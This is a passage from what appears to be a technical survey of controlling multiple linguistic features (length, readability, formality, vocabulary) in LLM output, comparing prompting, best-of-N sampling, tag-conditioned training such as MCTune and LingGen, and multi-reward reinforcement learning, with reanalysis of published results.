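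In these texts, harder reading tends to go with more formal language. Llama-3.3-70B and the largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test missed the target by more when a request ran against this pattern, such as asking for text that was harder to read but less formal. Even when the prompt asked only for harder text and didn't mention formality, the rewrites tended to become more formal.

Llama-3.1-8B introduced correlations between features that didn't come from the source texts. The researchers took a large set of its rewrites and used a regression to predict each measured feature from the source text and the request. In the variation that the regression left unexplained, many pairs of features that rose together in the source texts moved in opposite directions. The analysis doesn't show where these correlations came from, which could be the model's original training data, its later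 training as an assistant, or both.

Unusual source texts weren't the main difficulty either. The researchers had weighted their sample so that texts with rare combinations of features appeared as often as ordinary ones. Without the weighting, the errors were slightly larger.

### Rewording the request

If vague prompts caused the problem, more explicit ones should fix it. Chang and colleagues tried several wordings with Llama-3.1-8B. Their standard prompt named the changes and told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. Other versions left out that restriction, had the model propose edits before rewriting, or supplied a list of editing suggestions. As a weak baseline, they tried a prompt that asked only for something vague, such as a "higher-quality" text.

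The biggest improvement was in the amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt dropped the instruction to leave everything else alone and added editing suggestions. That instruction probably makes the model edit less overall, so it makes the requested changes too small. Orthogonality remained high under every wording, although a few lowered it somewhat.

The editing suggestions may have caused some of the side effects. One published prompt asks for a text that is longer, more formal and less varied in vocabulary. Reading difficulty should stay the same, but the prompt's first suggestion, which came from the model's own earlier proposals, is to combine short sentences into longer and more complex ones. The study's reading-grade formula adds 3.9 grades for every ten words added to the average sentence, so a model that followed this suggestion would make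 the text more difficult without being asked to.

Adding examples to the prompt has not reliably helped. Lorandi and Belz found that Falcon and Llama 2, both from 2023, controlled sentiment and topic together better with an instruction alone than with an instruction and examples.

### Choosing the best of many rewrites

A model samples its words, so the same prompt can produce many different rewrites. *Best-of-N sampling* generates $N$ of them, measures each and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With $N = 4$, Chang and colleagues reduced the median error of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.404, lower than a single attempt by any model they tested, including GPT-4.1 (0.429). Median orthogonality fell to 0.673.

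The selection step leaves the model itself unchanged. Any good rewrite it finds must be one that the model could already produce, and if such rewrites were common, a single attempt would usually find one. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a model's rewrites for some request are good enough. The chance of getting at least one in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If one rewrite in a hundred is good enough, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, four attempts 3.9% and 128 attempts 72%. A model can therefore fail almost every time a user asks and still be capable of the right answer. This is the researchers' argument for further training: it could make the good rewrites more likely without having to teach the model something entirely new. (In a simpler test with two dimensions, reinforcement learning did bring the average error below that of the best of 128 samples.)

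The argument has limits. Each doubling of $N$ lowered the median error by at most 0.031, and there are five doublings between 4 and 128. So for half the requests, even the best of 128 rewrites had a sizeable error of at least 0.25. Good rewrites for those requests may be rarer still, or the model may be unable to produce them.

Best-of-N also selects candidates with the same formulas as the final score. Among 128 candidates, some will score well because of a tagging mistake or an odd syllable count, and the method will tend to pick them. It also takes a lot of computation, since making 128 attempts at each of the 2,048 requests means generating more than 262,000 rewrites.

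### Features that are easier to request

Some features are easier to control with a prompt than others. In *LLM Output Compliance with Handcrafted Linguistic Features* (2025), Olar gave five leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Command R+) a prompt with ten numerical instructions. These covered features such as the number of words and sentences, the variety of verbs and adjectives, the reading grade, and the age at which people typically learn the words used. The targets were averages from 1,000 CNN articles or 1,000 Yelp reviews, and the prompt also gave the lowest and highest value in each collection.

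Each model reworded an excerpt from *Tristram Shandy* ten times without the instructions and ten times with them, using the CNN targets. Olar squared each version's distance from the target, added up the ten squares and took the square root, so dividing the result by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a typical distance per text. With the instructions, the typical distance from the target word count fell for all five models, by about 40 words for GPT-4o and 324 for Command R+. On reading grade, three models came about half a grade closer to the target, but GPT-4o and Gemini moved further away, by half a grade and 1.3 grades respectively.

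Olar concludes that models comply better with concrete instructions, such as a word count, than with abstract ones, such as variety of vocabulary. The CNN results support this only in part, because the variety of verbs and adjectives also moved toward the target for all five models. But those scores tend to rise with text length, so some of the gain may have come from getting the length right. When the source was a sonnet by Oscar Wilde and the targets came from Yelp, the instructions mostly made the results worse. The experiment used one outside text for each collection. It also never tested the ten instructions separately, so it can't show whether they interfered with each other.

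A model can change a text a lot without being asked. Olar had the models reword a CNN article whose features were already close to the averages, with other articles in the prompt as examples. Without the numerical instructions, Gemini's versions typically missed the average length by more than 400 words. A user who wants the length to stay the same may need to say so.

*Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026), a study of Arabic texts written for set levels of language learner, found a similar ordering. Surface features followed the prompt most closely, features of sentence structure varied more, and detailed grammatical patterns were the hardest to control. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can state a surface feature directly, whereas the grammatical patterns emerge from the writing as a whole. The study's best prompt still scored 0.995 for agreement with the target reading levels,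 so a text can have the right overall level, which may be all a teacher needs, even when its detailed features are off.

### Models from 2025

The newest models in these experiments came out in the second half of 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

Zhou and colleagues published the most recent test of length and reading difficulty together in September 2026. As described earlier, the three models came close to the requested length but usually missed the range of difficulty. The test requested five difficulty levels equally often, though two passages per model failed to generate. A program that always wrote at the same grade would therefore be right about one time in five. Grok-4.1-fast did no better than that, with 8 hits out of 38, while gpt-5-mini and gemini-3-flash had 12 each. The passages may still have become harder as the requested level rose. A model that always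 wrote two grades too high would miss most of the ranges, even though its passages would follow the requested order perfectly.

The good results on length depended on adjusting the word counts in the prompts. In trial runs the models wrote too little, and the shortfall grew as the requested text became easier. To get 300 words, the system asked for 420 at the easiest level and 300 at the two hardest. The models evidently associated easy text with short text. Adding a loop that measured each draft and had a model edit it raised the share of texts that met the difficulty target above 90%, so the targets were achievable.

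The same link appears in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, June 2026), a study of answers to scientific questions. The researchers gave models 98 questions with reference answers written by experts. In one prompt, they asked for five versions of each answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They then measured length, the number of separate facts, and jargon, defined as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones. All three should rise with the reader's level.

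Length rose reliably across the five versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 made every version longer than the one before it for 99% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, but its jargon rose at all four steps for only 46% of the questions, and the number of facts rose at all four for 33%. This is a strict test, because five versions in random order would pass it less than 1% of the time. If each step were equally difficult, 46% would mean getting about 82% of the steps right.

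The steps weren't equally difficult, though. Between the last two readers, a postdoc and a senior researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the jargon for only 55% of the questions. It is debatable whether a senior researcher needs more jargon than a postdoc, so some of these failures may be due to the choice of target rather than the model. But the overall result held when Panigrahi and August widened the range of readers to run from a child to an expert. It also matches a preliminary study with GPT-5 mini, in which 10 of the 16 participants wanted the levels to be more distinct.

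## Training a model on target values written into its input

Prompting relies on whatever link a model already has between a phrase such as "slightly more formal" and an amount of formality. Training can build that link directly. Researchers measure the style of many existing texts, then train the model to produce each text from an input that includes its measured values. A user can then put the desired values in the same place. Researchers call this *conditioning* on the values, and they call the written values tags or control tokens.

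### Forerunners

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained a model that takes target values for six properties as input. They split about a million film reviews into 2.8 million sentences and automatically labelled each one for theme, sentiment, length, whether it was descriptive, whether it was personal, and whether a professional critic wrote it. For example, a sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than today's transformers, and it received all six labels again at every word.

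Control was best for labels based on a simple rule about words. Every sentence requested as personal contained "I" or "my", and 85.7% of those requested as descriptive had enough adjectives to qualify. Control over length was less precise. Sentences requested at 11 to 20 words averaged 20.6, so at least a fifth of them must have been too long. People comparing pairs of sentences correctly picked the one meant to sound professional 72.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

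The researchers scored each property separately, so these figures don't show how often a sentence had all six. They also tested whether the model could produce a combination missing from its training data. They removed all 75,421 personal sentences about the plot, retrained the model and prompted it for such sentences. It could still produce them, though less reliably. All of the outputs were personal and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on all the data.

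Later systems used the same approach with different labels. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it through CTRL, a 2019 model whose control codes came from facts about a text's origin, such as its web address or Reddit forum. ACCESS (2020) simplified sentences to set levels of length, vocabulary and sentence structure. SteerLM (2023) applied the approach to assistants. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes SteerLM, one model learns to rate responses on several attributes and then rates a large set of existing responses. The assistant then trains on those responses with their ratings in its input.

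### How multi-control tuning works

Nguyen and colleagues applied conditioning to exact linguistic counts in 2024, under the name multi-control tuning, or MCTune. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but later papers still use the method as a baseline. It has four steps:

1. **Measure.** The LFTK toolkit computes 14 features of every answer in an existing instruction-tuning dataset. These are the numbers of words, nouns, verbs and adjectives, the number of distinct ones of each, the four ratios of distinct to total, the reading ease and the reading time.
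2. **Sample.** For each answer, a program picks a random number from one to five and then that many features at random.
3. **Write the tags.** The program adds the chosen values to the end of the prompt in square brackets, for example `t_word: 6` for six words. The start of the prompt explains all 14 abbreviations.
4. **Train.** The model learns to predict the existing answer one token at a time, as in ordinary instruction tuning.

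Let $x_i$ be an instruction, $y_i$ its existing answer and $C_i$ the set of sampled features. With $g$ as the measuring function, $g_{C_i}(y_i)$ is the list of values in the tags. The loss over $N$ examples is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\big(y_{i,k}\mid x_i,\; g_{C_i}(y_i),\; y_{i,<k}\big),$$

where $y_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the answer, $y_{i,<k}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Without the term $g_{C_i}(y_i)$, this is the usual loss for instruction tuning.

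The method needs no new data because a tool can measure the target values from existing answers. If an answer has 61 words, it is also a correct answer to the same instruction with "61 words" added. Any collection of questions and answers can be relabelled this way, and each answer will match its targets exactly unless the tool miscounts. Sampling only a few features at a time also makes the examples more like real requests, since most users care about only some features.

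The loss has a weakness, though. It never measures a text that the model itself writes, so training doesn't penalise a miss of ten words any more than a miss of one. The model learns to use a tag only because the tag makes the next token easier to predict. Castillo and colleagues state the limit on this benefit for their own model. If $C$ is the text so far, $Y$ the text to come and $F$ the control signal, the signal can lower the expected loss by at most

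$$H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid C,F) = I(Y;F\mid C).$$

$H$ measures the uncertainty about the coming text, and $I$ is the information that the signal adds to the earlier text. A word count adds information about when the answer will end, but a tag with the same value in every training example adds none, so the model doesn't learn to use it.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) makes a related criticism of SteerLM, whose training did not explicitly enforce the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0 adds a stage to enforce them, in which the trained model writes several responses to each request and a further loss moves it toward those whose ratings from a reward model match the requested values.

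*One Model for All* (2026) describes tags, such as one that sets formality to "high", as easier to interpret but less precise than numerical inputs. That description doesn't fit MCTune, whose tags contain numbers, so any imprecision comes from how the model learns to use those numbers.

### Tests of MCTune

Nguyen and colleagues trained one model on 45,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and another on 40,000 examples from a similar set called WizardLM. They kept 2,000 examples from each set for testing.

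The researchers based the test targets on the measured values of the reference answer, because targets chosen at random would produce absurd requests, such as a short story in six words. They rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, added random noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and converted the result back to the original units. For example, if answer lengths have a standard deviation of 80 words and the reference answer has 100 words, a typical target at $\sigma = 0.1$ would be 92 or 108 words.

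A program then checked each target vector against a list of rules. For example, the nouns, verbs and adjectives together can't outnumber the total words in the text. If a target broke a rule, the program drew new ones until one passed.

These rules don't catch every contradiction. The toolkit calculates reading time by dividing the word count by 240, and it calculates each of the four ratios from two of the counts, so five of the 14 features follow from the other nine. The noise changes each feature separately, and no rule checks that the features are still consistent. A request could therefore specify 120 words and a reading time of 0.55 minutes, which corresponds to 132 words. The conflicts are small at these noise levels, but they make some requests impossible to meet exactly.

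The targets are also close to the values a good answer would have had anyway. The test seldom includes an unusual combination, such as formal but easy to read. Larger models had more trouble with such combinations in the rewriting experiments of Chang and colleagues.

The table gives some of the scaled errors on Alpaca-GPT4, where lower is better. The last column is calculated from the published values for all 14 features.

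| System | Words | Nouns | Variety of vocabulary | Reading ease | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| MCTune | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

MCTune's average error was about a quarter lower than that of plain fine-tuning. This comparison is informative because both models started from the same weights and trained on the same answers. The comparison with OpenAI's models is less informative, because the plainly fine-tuned model also had a lower average error than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, even though it had never trained on a tag. The targets lie close to the dataset's own answers, so a model that has learned to write answers of the usual length for that dataset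 has an advantage even without using the tags. Nguyen and colleagues mention this advantage, and also found that ChatGPT tended to write too much regardless of the tags.

MCTune's gain was smaller with Mistral-7B, another model from 2023. It lowered the average error from 0.385 to 0.359, and control of vocabulary variety became slightly worse.

To check whether the tags had made the answers worse, the researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversations. GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers of the two Llama models, and MCTune had a win rate of 51.25% over plain fine-tuning. If a tie counts as half a win, as is common on this benchmark, that is barely above the 50% expected from two equally good models. The result suggests that training with tags did no harm, but it only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that such training makes answers better.

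They also varied the number of tags from one to 14, using 100 test instructions. Although the model was trained with at most five tags at once, its average error per feature stayed roughly stable beyond five. The error was highest with only a few tags, both for MCTune and for plain fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the features overlap, so a model that misreads the word count may still get the length right from the reading time. Because the figures are averages per feature, they don't show how often a text met all 14 targets together.

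This model wrote the definition of inflation discussed earlier, which had 56 words by the tool's count instead of 54, but exactly the nine verbs and eight distinct verbs the prompt asked for. When the researchers asked for 109 words, 15 verbs and 14 distinct verbs, they got 113, 16 and 15. The longer answer also wrongly says that raising prices on purpose "is called deflation". Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model follows the tags loosely and struggles to match them exactly.

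### LingGen

MCTune gives the model numbers as text, so the model has to work out the value of "54" from one or more tokens. *LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, EACL, March 2026) instead feeds the values in as quantities. It controls 40 features, including the number of clauses, rare words and named entities, and the age at which people typically learn the words used.

LingGen also has a different task. It receives only a list of target values, with no instruction or topic, and writes any text of up to 100 tokens that fits them. It is built on OPT-350M, a small model from 2022, which the researchers trained with an adapter on 6.8 million short texts from web pages and language-research datasets.

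A small network, the attribute encoder, prepares the targets. It first standardises each target by subtracting the feature's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. It then turns the standardised value $z_i$ into a vector,

$$W z_i + c + t_i,$$

where $W$ and $c$ are the same for all features and $t_i$ identifies the feature, so that a high word count doesn't look like a high noun count. Two transformer layers let these vectors influence one another. The encoder then keeps the largest value in each position across the vectors, which always gives a single vector however many features the user specifies.

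LingGen adds this vector to the marker that opens the text. Every later token can use the marker through attention, which gives a transformer access to earlier positions. Adding the vector to every token instead raised perplexity from 16.3 to 733.8, which means the text was close to gibberish.

Users may specify one feature or all 40, so training has to cover both. For every training text, a program hides a random fraction $x$ of the features. It draws the fraction from a truncated Pareto distribution, a curve that starts high and falls steeply:

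$$p(x) = \frac{b}{1-2^{-b}}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+x)^{b+1}}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

With the chosen setting, $b = 5$, half of the training texts have less than about 14% of their features hidden, or roughly six of the 40. About one text in ten has more than half hidden, and about one in 500 has only one visible feature. These figures are calculated from the formula. LingGen therefore trains mostly on long lists of targets, whereas MCTune trains on lists of one to five.

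In a comparison of masking methods, the squared error was 0.90 with this scheme, 1.01 with no masking and 1.13 with a fixed masking rate of 30%. LingGen also scores 0.90 in the main results when all 40 features are specified. If the comparison used that setting, it gives little evidence of how well the scheme works when only a few features are specified, which is the case masking is meant for.

### Testing LingGen's results table

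Elgaar and Amiri compared LingGen with 11 other systems. They measured the squared difference between requested and actual values on the standardised scale, averaged over requests for 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 features. They tested four slow systems only with 40 features. PTG, a 2024 method, conditions on a learned representation placed before the text. The systems marked "during generation" leave the model's weights unchanged and steer its output as the text is generated.

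| System | Type | Squared error | Perplexity | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M with no targets | None | 2.00 | 12.7 | 25 |
| LingGen | Training | 1.08 | 15.4 | 25 |
| PTG | Training | 1.71 | 21.5 | 76 |
| MCTune, Llama 2 7B | Training | 2.44 | 5.8 | 68 |
| MCTune, OPT-350M | Training | 11.46 | 16.4 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 14.5 | 162 |
| Mix&Match (40 features only) | During generation | 1.58 | 165.0 | 5,882 |
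| BOLT | During generation | 2.08 | 12.0 | 114 |
| PiLM (40 features only) | During generation | 2.12 | 17.7 | 2,102 |
| Guided Decoding | During generation | 3.74 | 20.5 | 112 |
| COLD (40 features only) | During generation | 3.99 | 11.3 | 3,846 |
| PPLM (40 features only) | During generation | 5.99 | 10.7 | 1,515 |

LingGen has the lowest error and is as fast as the model without control, because the encoder runs only once per text. But the errors are hard to interpret without knowing the error of a system that ignores the request.

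That score can be calculated. On the standardised scale, every feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across ordinary texts. Let $T$ be the target and $O$ the value in the output. If the output is an unrelated text from the same distribution, the expected squared error is the sum of the two variances:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(O-T)^2\big] = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

If the output always has the average value, then $O = 0$ and the expected error is only the variance of the target, which is 1. The uncontrolled OPT-350M scored 2.00, the expected error for text unrelated to the request.

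By this measure, most of the systems did no better than unrelated text. Only LingGen, Mix&Match and PTG scored below 2. LingGen's 1.08 is still slightly worse than the 1 that a system with no control over these features would get by always writing text of average length, difficulty and so on.

LingGen may still have some control over the features despite its error of 1.08, because its outputs vary. If they vary as much as ordinary texts and their correlation with the targets is $r$, the expected error is $2 - 2r$, so 1.08 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. This would be moderate control, but the errors would be so large that always aiming for the average would do about as well.

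The errors for individual features look much better. The table shows the average absolute error for the four features that Elgaar and Amiri selected.

| System | Words | Content words | Rare words | Ratio of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M with no targets | 14.08 | 6.89 | 3.56 | 11% |
| LingGen | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 6% |
| PTG | 8.44 | 5.20 | 3.10 | 9% |
| MCTune, Llama 2 7B | 16.24 | 9.19 | 5.16 | 11% |
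| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 | 8% |

LingGen missed the target word count by fewer than two words on average, while uncontrolled text missed it by 14. Errors on individual features can be roughly converted to the standardised scale to compare them with the overall result. If the error distributions of both systems have the same shape, LingGen's squared error on word count is about $2 \times (1.76/14.08)^2$, or 0.03. The same calculation gives about 0.09 for content words, 0.26 for rare words and 0.60 for the ratio of distinct words. The other 36 features would need to average about 1.0 to 1.2 to bring the overall average to between 0.90 and 1.08.

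LingGen therefore seems to control length very well and many other features poorly. Much of the difference may come from rare features among the 40, such as the number of laws or sums of money that a text mentions. If one text in 100 mentions a law, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a single unwanted mention adds about 100 to the squared error for that feature. A few such errors can outweigh thousands of accurate word counts. The published samples also show weak control of sentence structure. Asked for two sentences with three dependent clauses, LingGen wrote two sentences about *The Vampire Diaries* with none.

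The results by number of features also qualify LingGen's lead.

| System | 1 feature | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M with no targets | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| LingGen | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| PTG | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| MCTune, Llama 2 7B | 3.15 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 2.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.22 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.36 | 3.11 |

PTG clearly beat LingGen when all 40 features were specified, but it failed when only a few were, with an error about as large as that of unrelated text. LingGen's error varied much less with the number of features, but it beat the score for always writing average text only when all 40 were specified. Its success also depended on the underlying model. It scored 2.04 on Pythia-410M and 2.47 on GPT-2, no better than ignoring the request.

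MCTune's error of 2.44 is worse than that of unrelated text, and the method missed the word count by more than uncontrolled OPT-350M did. The tags therefore had no useful effect in this test. In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests of Llama 2 7B, however, the tags reduced the error on all 14 features. LingGen's test is very different, because it has no instructions, takes its targets from fragments of web text, and covers 40 features. Elgaar and Amiri also used their own reimplementation of MCTune. The score of 2.44 is evidence that their version didn't transfer to this task, but it doesn't establish that numerical tags are ineffective in general.

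The average error can mislead. Llama 3.1 70B had a worse overall error than BOLT, 3.11 compared with 2.08, but it missed the requested length by an average of 10.43 words, while BOLT missed by 25.21. In one extreme failure, Llama was asked for 11 rare words in four sentences and produced 30, in prose about "nuanced dialectics" and "grandiose rhetoric".

Elgaar and Amiri also used LingGen to test whether specifying one feature affects control of another. They generated 16,000 texts, each with 20 randomly chosen features, and compared the error on one feature with and without a second feature among the 20. Specifying the number of sentences improved control of words per sentence. Specifying the ratio of distinct words worsened control of total length and reading level, probably because longer texts have to repeat more words. Some of these effects follow from the definitions of the features,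 so any accurate system would show them.

### Successors

Work on text simplification clearly shows a limit on what a model can learn from a tag. *Taming CATS* (Hubarava and Gao, 2026) trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of complex and simplified texts. It put a tag with the simplified text's measured value, such as a reading grade of 4.0, at the start of the reply and used the ordinary next-token loss. Each model learned only one attribute, so the study doesn't test joint control.

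The models learned to follow reading levels, although not precisely. On average, Qwen3-8B missed the requested grade by 1.03 grades on simplified sentences from public administration and by 2.34 on medical sentences. Model size made little difference on the administrative sentences, where the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen missed by 1.22 grades and the 14-billion-parameter one by 1.06.

The models did not reliably learn to shorten text to a requested fraction of its length. In three of the four datasets, the simplified sentences are about as long as the originals, so the tag is nearly always close to 1.0 and carries almost no information. In the published results, Qwen3-8B missed the requested fraction by only 0.04 on the administrative sentences, but a model that never shortened anything would also score well there. Relabelling existing data avoids the need to collect new examples, but it can't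 add variation that the data lack.

The dialogue system in *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (2025) takes one setting for vocabulary and readability and another for sentence structure, so a user can raise one while lowering the other.

Castillo and colleagues moved conditioning into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Mancelle-3B, their model of about 3 billion parameters, reads control signals through a separate channel that the text can't alter. The signals cover 844 groups of features that the researchers extracted from another model's activations, and each stretch of training text comes with a list of features that are present or absent. An LLM judge rated requested concepts as more strongly expressed than with four methods applied to Pythia-2.8B, an already trained model of similar size.

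The researchers also compared tags with plain-language instructions by fine-tuning two versions of Pythia on the same steered conversations. One version read a plain-language instruction, and the other read a SteerLM-style list of features with levels. The plain-language version steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B, while the list version steered less strongly. Each test asked for a single concept, such as a topic, and the judge scored how clearly the concept appeared, how fluent the reply was and how well it followed the instruction. The tests do not show that either version can control exact amounts or several features at once.

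The closest recent test of joint control is Nishida and Ishiguro's *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026). They asked Qwen3-VL models, which accept images, to describe a photograph in one sentence. Each request specified basic or advanced vocabulary, simple or complex sentence structure, and a length of 10 to 14 or 20 to 24 words. A sentence can satisfy at most one of the eight combinations, so a model that ignored the request would succeed at most 12.5% of the time.

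The researchers had a 125-billion-parameter model write descriptions for each combination, rather than labelling existing texts, and kept the ones that met all the rules. This gave them 219 examples of every combination, however unusual. Training on only 1,752 examples in total raised the share of descriptions that met every requirement exactly. On 100 new images, that share rose from 24.5% to 48.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 24.3% to 49.1% for the 8-billion model, and from 19.1% to 50.8% for the 32-billion model. A second stage, which trained the models on pairs in which one description met every rule and the other broke exactly one, added between 0.6 and 3.4 percentage points.

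Vocabulary caused most of the remaining failures. On an earlier set of images, with two words of leeway on length, the 4-billion-parameter model after both stages met the vocabulary rule in 64.8% of cases, the sentence-structure rule in 96.6% and the length rule in 95.6%. Some of the vocabulary failures may come from the prompt's wording, which specified "a few" more advanced words, while the rule required at least 35% of the content words to be advanced.

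The requests also affected one another. Asking for complex sentence structure reduced exact compliance with the length range by about 11 points, although it added only about one word on average. Twenty-four people also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how hard the words and sentence structure of 160 descriptions would be for someone learning English. Asking for advanced vocabulary raised the average vocabulary rating by 0.57, from 2.15 to 2.72, but asking for a longer sentence raised it more, by 0.73.

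The same rules selected the training examples and scored the results, so the models may have learned to satisfy the rules more than the requests behind them. In a blinded comparison, 16 people rated how well descriptions from the 4-billion-parameter model fitted each request. Training raised the rating for length from 4.37 to 4.71 out of 5 but barely changed the ratings for vocabulary and sentence structure. Most ratings were already at the maximum, so there was little room to detect improvement.

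The training also transferred poorly to new lengths in the largest model. Nishida and Ishiguro changed the ranges to 15–20 and 30–40 words and allowed several sentences. The 32-billion-parameter model met all three requirements in 4.75% of cases before training and 11.5% after the first stage. It failed mostly because it kept writing past the limit. They added a rule that stopped the text at the end of the first sentence where it had enough words and sentences. With this rule, the untrained model succeeded in 35.0% of cases and the trained one in 34.6%.

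## Training with several rewards and choosing the trade-off

Unlike conditioning on tags, reinforcement learning scores texts the model itself writes. It needs one number per response, but a request for several features produces several scores. The formula that combines these scores affects which combinations of features the model learns to produce.

### The weighted sum and its blind spot

The usual formula is the weighted sum introduced earlier, in which each reward counts in proportion to its preference weight. If all the weights are positive, the outcome with the highest sum is always on the Pareto front, because any outcome that improved one objective without worsening another would have a higher sum. But some outcomes on the Pareto front never have the highest sum, whatever the weights.

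Suppose a model can produce only three outcomes, scored on two objectives, and let $w$ be the weight on the first.

| Outcome | Scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | $0.1 + 0.8w$ |
| B | (0.45, 0.45) | $0.45$ |
| C | (0.1, 0.9) | $0.9 - 0.8w$ |

B is on the Pareto front, because A is worse than B on the second objective and C is worse on the first. B has a higher weighted sum than A only when $w$ is below 0.4375, and a higher one than C only when $w$ is above 0.5625. No weight meets both conditions, so training on a weighted sum always favours A or C. On a graph, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (0.5, 0.5).

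Lee and colleagues call the points that a weighted sum can select "supported", and the guarantee they prove for their own method covers only those points. They also note that the blind spot disappears if a model can mix its behaviours freely. A model that produced A half the time and C the other half would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both objectives. That average is of little use for style, because someone who wants an email to be fairly formal and fairly funny would get either a stiff one or a silly one.

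A different formula can select B. One such formula rewards each text for the lower of its two scores, which is 0.45 for B and 0.1 for the others. Another rewards closeness to a target of (0.45, 0.45), which B meets exactly and the others miss by 0.57.

### Rewards from several style classifiers

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how each score enters the sum. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) compared several ways to combine the outputs of style classifiers. They trained Llama 2 7B to continue four-word openings taken from tweets, film reviews and Wikipedia. The targets were categories, such as negative and informal, so the experiments don't test control over how strongly the text shows each style.

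For each style, a classifier computes raw scores, or logits, which the softmax function turns into a probability $p_i$ that the text has the wanted style. The researchers tried five rewards:

- **Raw scores.** Add up the logits for the wanted styles.
- **Probabilities.** Add up the values of $p_i$.
- **Calibrated probabilities.** Divide the logits by a constant before applying softmax, so that the classifier's confidence better matches its accuracy.
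- **Binarised scores.** Count +1 for each style with $p_i$ of at least 0.5 and −1 for each of the others.
- **Dynamic weighting.** Recalculate the weights for every text, so that the style it most lacks counts most.

Raw scores have no upper limit, so a model can get a high reward from one style alone. A text with logits of 6 for negativity and −2 for informality gets a reward of 4, while a text with 1.5 for each gets only 3. If a positive logit means that the style is present, the binarised reward reverses the order, giving 0 to the first text and 2 to the second. Making an already negative text more negative then doesn't increase the reward.

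Dynamic weighting takes its weights from the gradient of each classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier finds the wanted style missing. For classifiers with two categories, taking the gradient with respect to the logits gives

$$g_i = \frac{1-p_i}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}.$$

A text with probabilities of 0.9 for negative and 0.2 for informal would get weights of 0.11 and 0.89.

The paper gives two incompatible formulas for using these weights. The first multiplies each classifier's score by its weight and adds the results. In the second, each style contributes $g_i(1-p_i)$, with a plus sign if $p_i$ is above 0.5 and a minus sign otherwise. Under this formula, a text with a probability of 0.6 for both styles would earn 0.4, but one with 0.99 for both would earn only 0.01. The highest rewards would go to texts just above the 0.5 threshold, so the choice of formula matters for reproducing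 the method.

The table shows the percentage of 2,000 test continuations that the classifiers judged to have both wanted styles.

| Reward | Negative and informal | Negative and formal |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.1 | 7.0 |
| Probabilities | 38.50 | 10.85 |
| Calibrated probabilities | 19.04 | 13.25 |
| Raw scores | 52.65 | 16.35 |
| Binarised scores | 56.80 | 38.90 |
| Dynamic weighting | 60.25 | 37.50 |

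(The 19.04 is probably a misprint, because 19.04% of 2,000 texts is not a whole number.)

Binarised scores and dynamic weighting clearly did best, especially on the rarer combination of negative and formal. The difference between them is small and does not consistently favour either, and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs. Binarising the scores, which takes one line of code, therefore gave nearly all of the benefit. de Langis and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations from dynamic weighting and raw scores. The raters preferred dynamic weighting for both style and naturalness, but the comparison left out binarised scores.

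The researchers used dynamic weighting for the remaining experiments. The next table gives the percentage of texts with both styles for each of the four combinations of sentiment and formality. GPT-4 received a plain instruction naming the styles.

| Combination | Llama 2 7B, untrained | Llama 2 7B, trained | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and formal | 35.0 | 70.3 | 94.5 |
| Negative and informal | 34.1 | 60.3 | 17.8 |
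| Positive and informal | 23.9 | 46.0 | 36.9 |
| Negative and formal | 7.0 | 37.5 | 60.8 |

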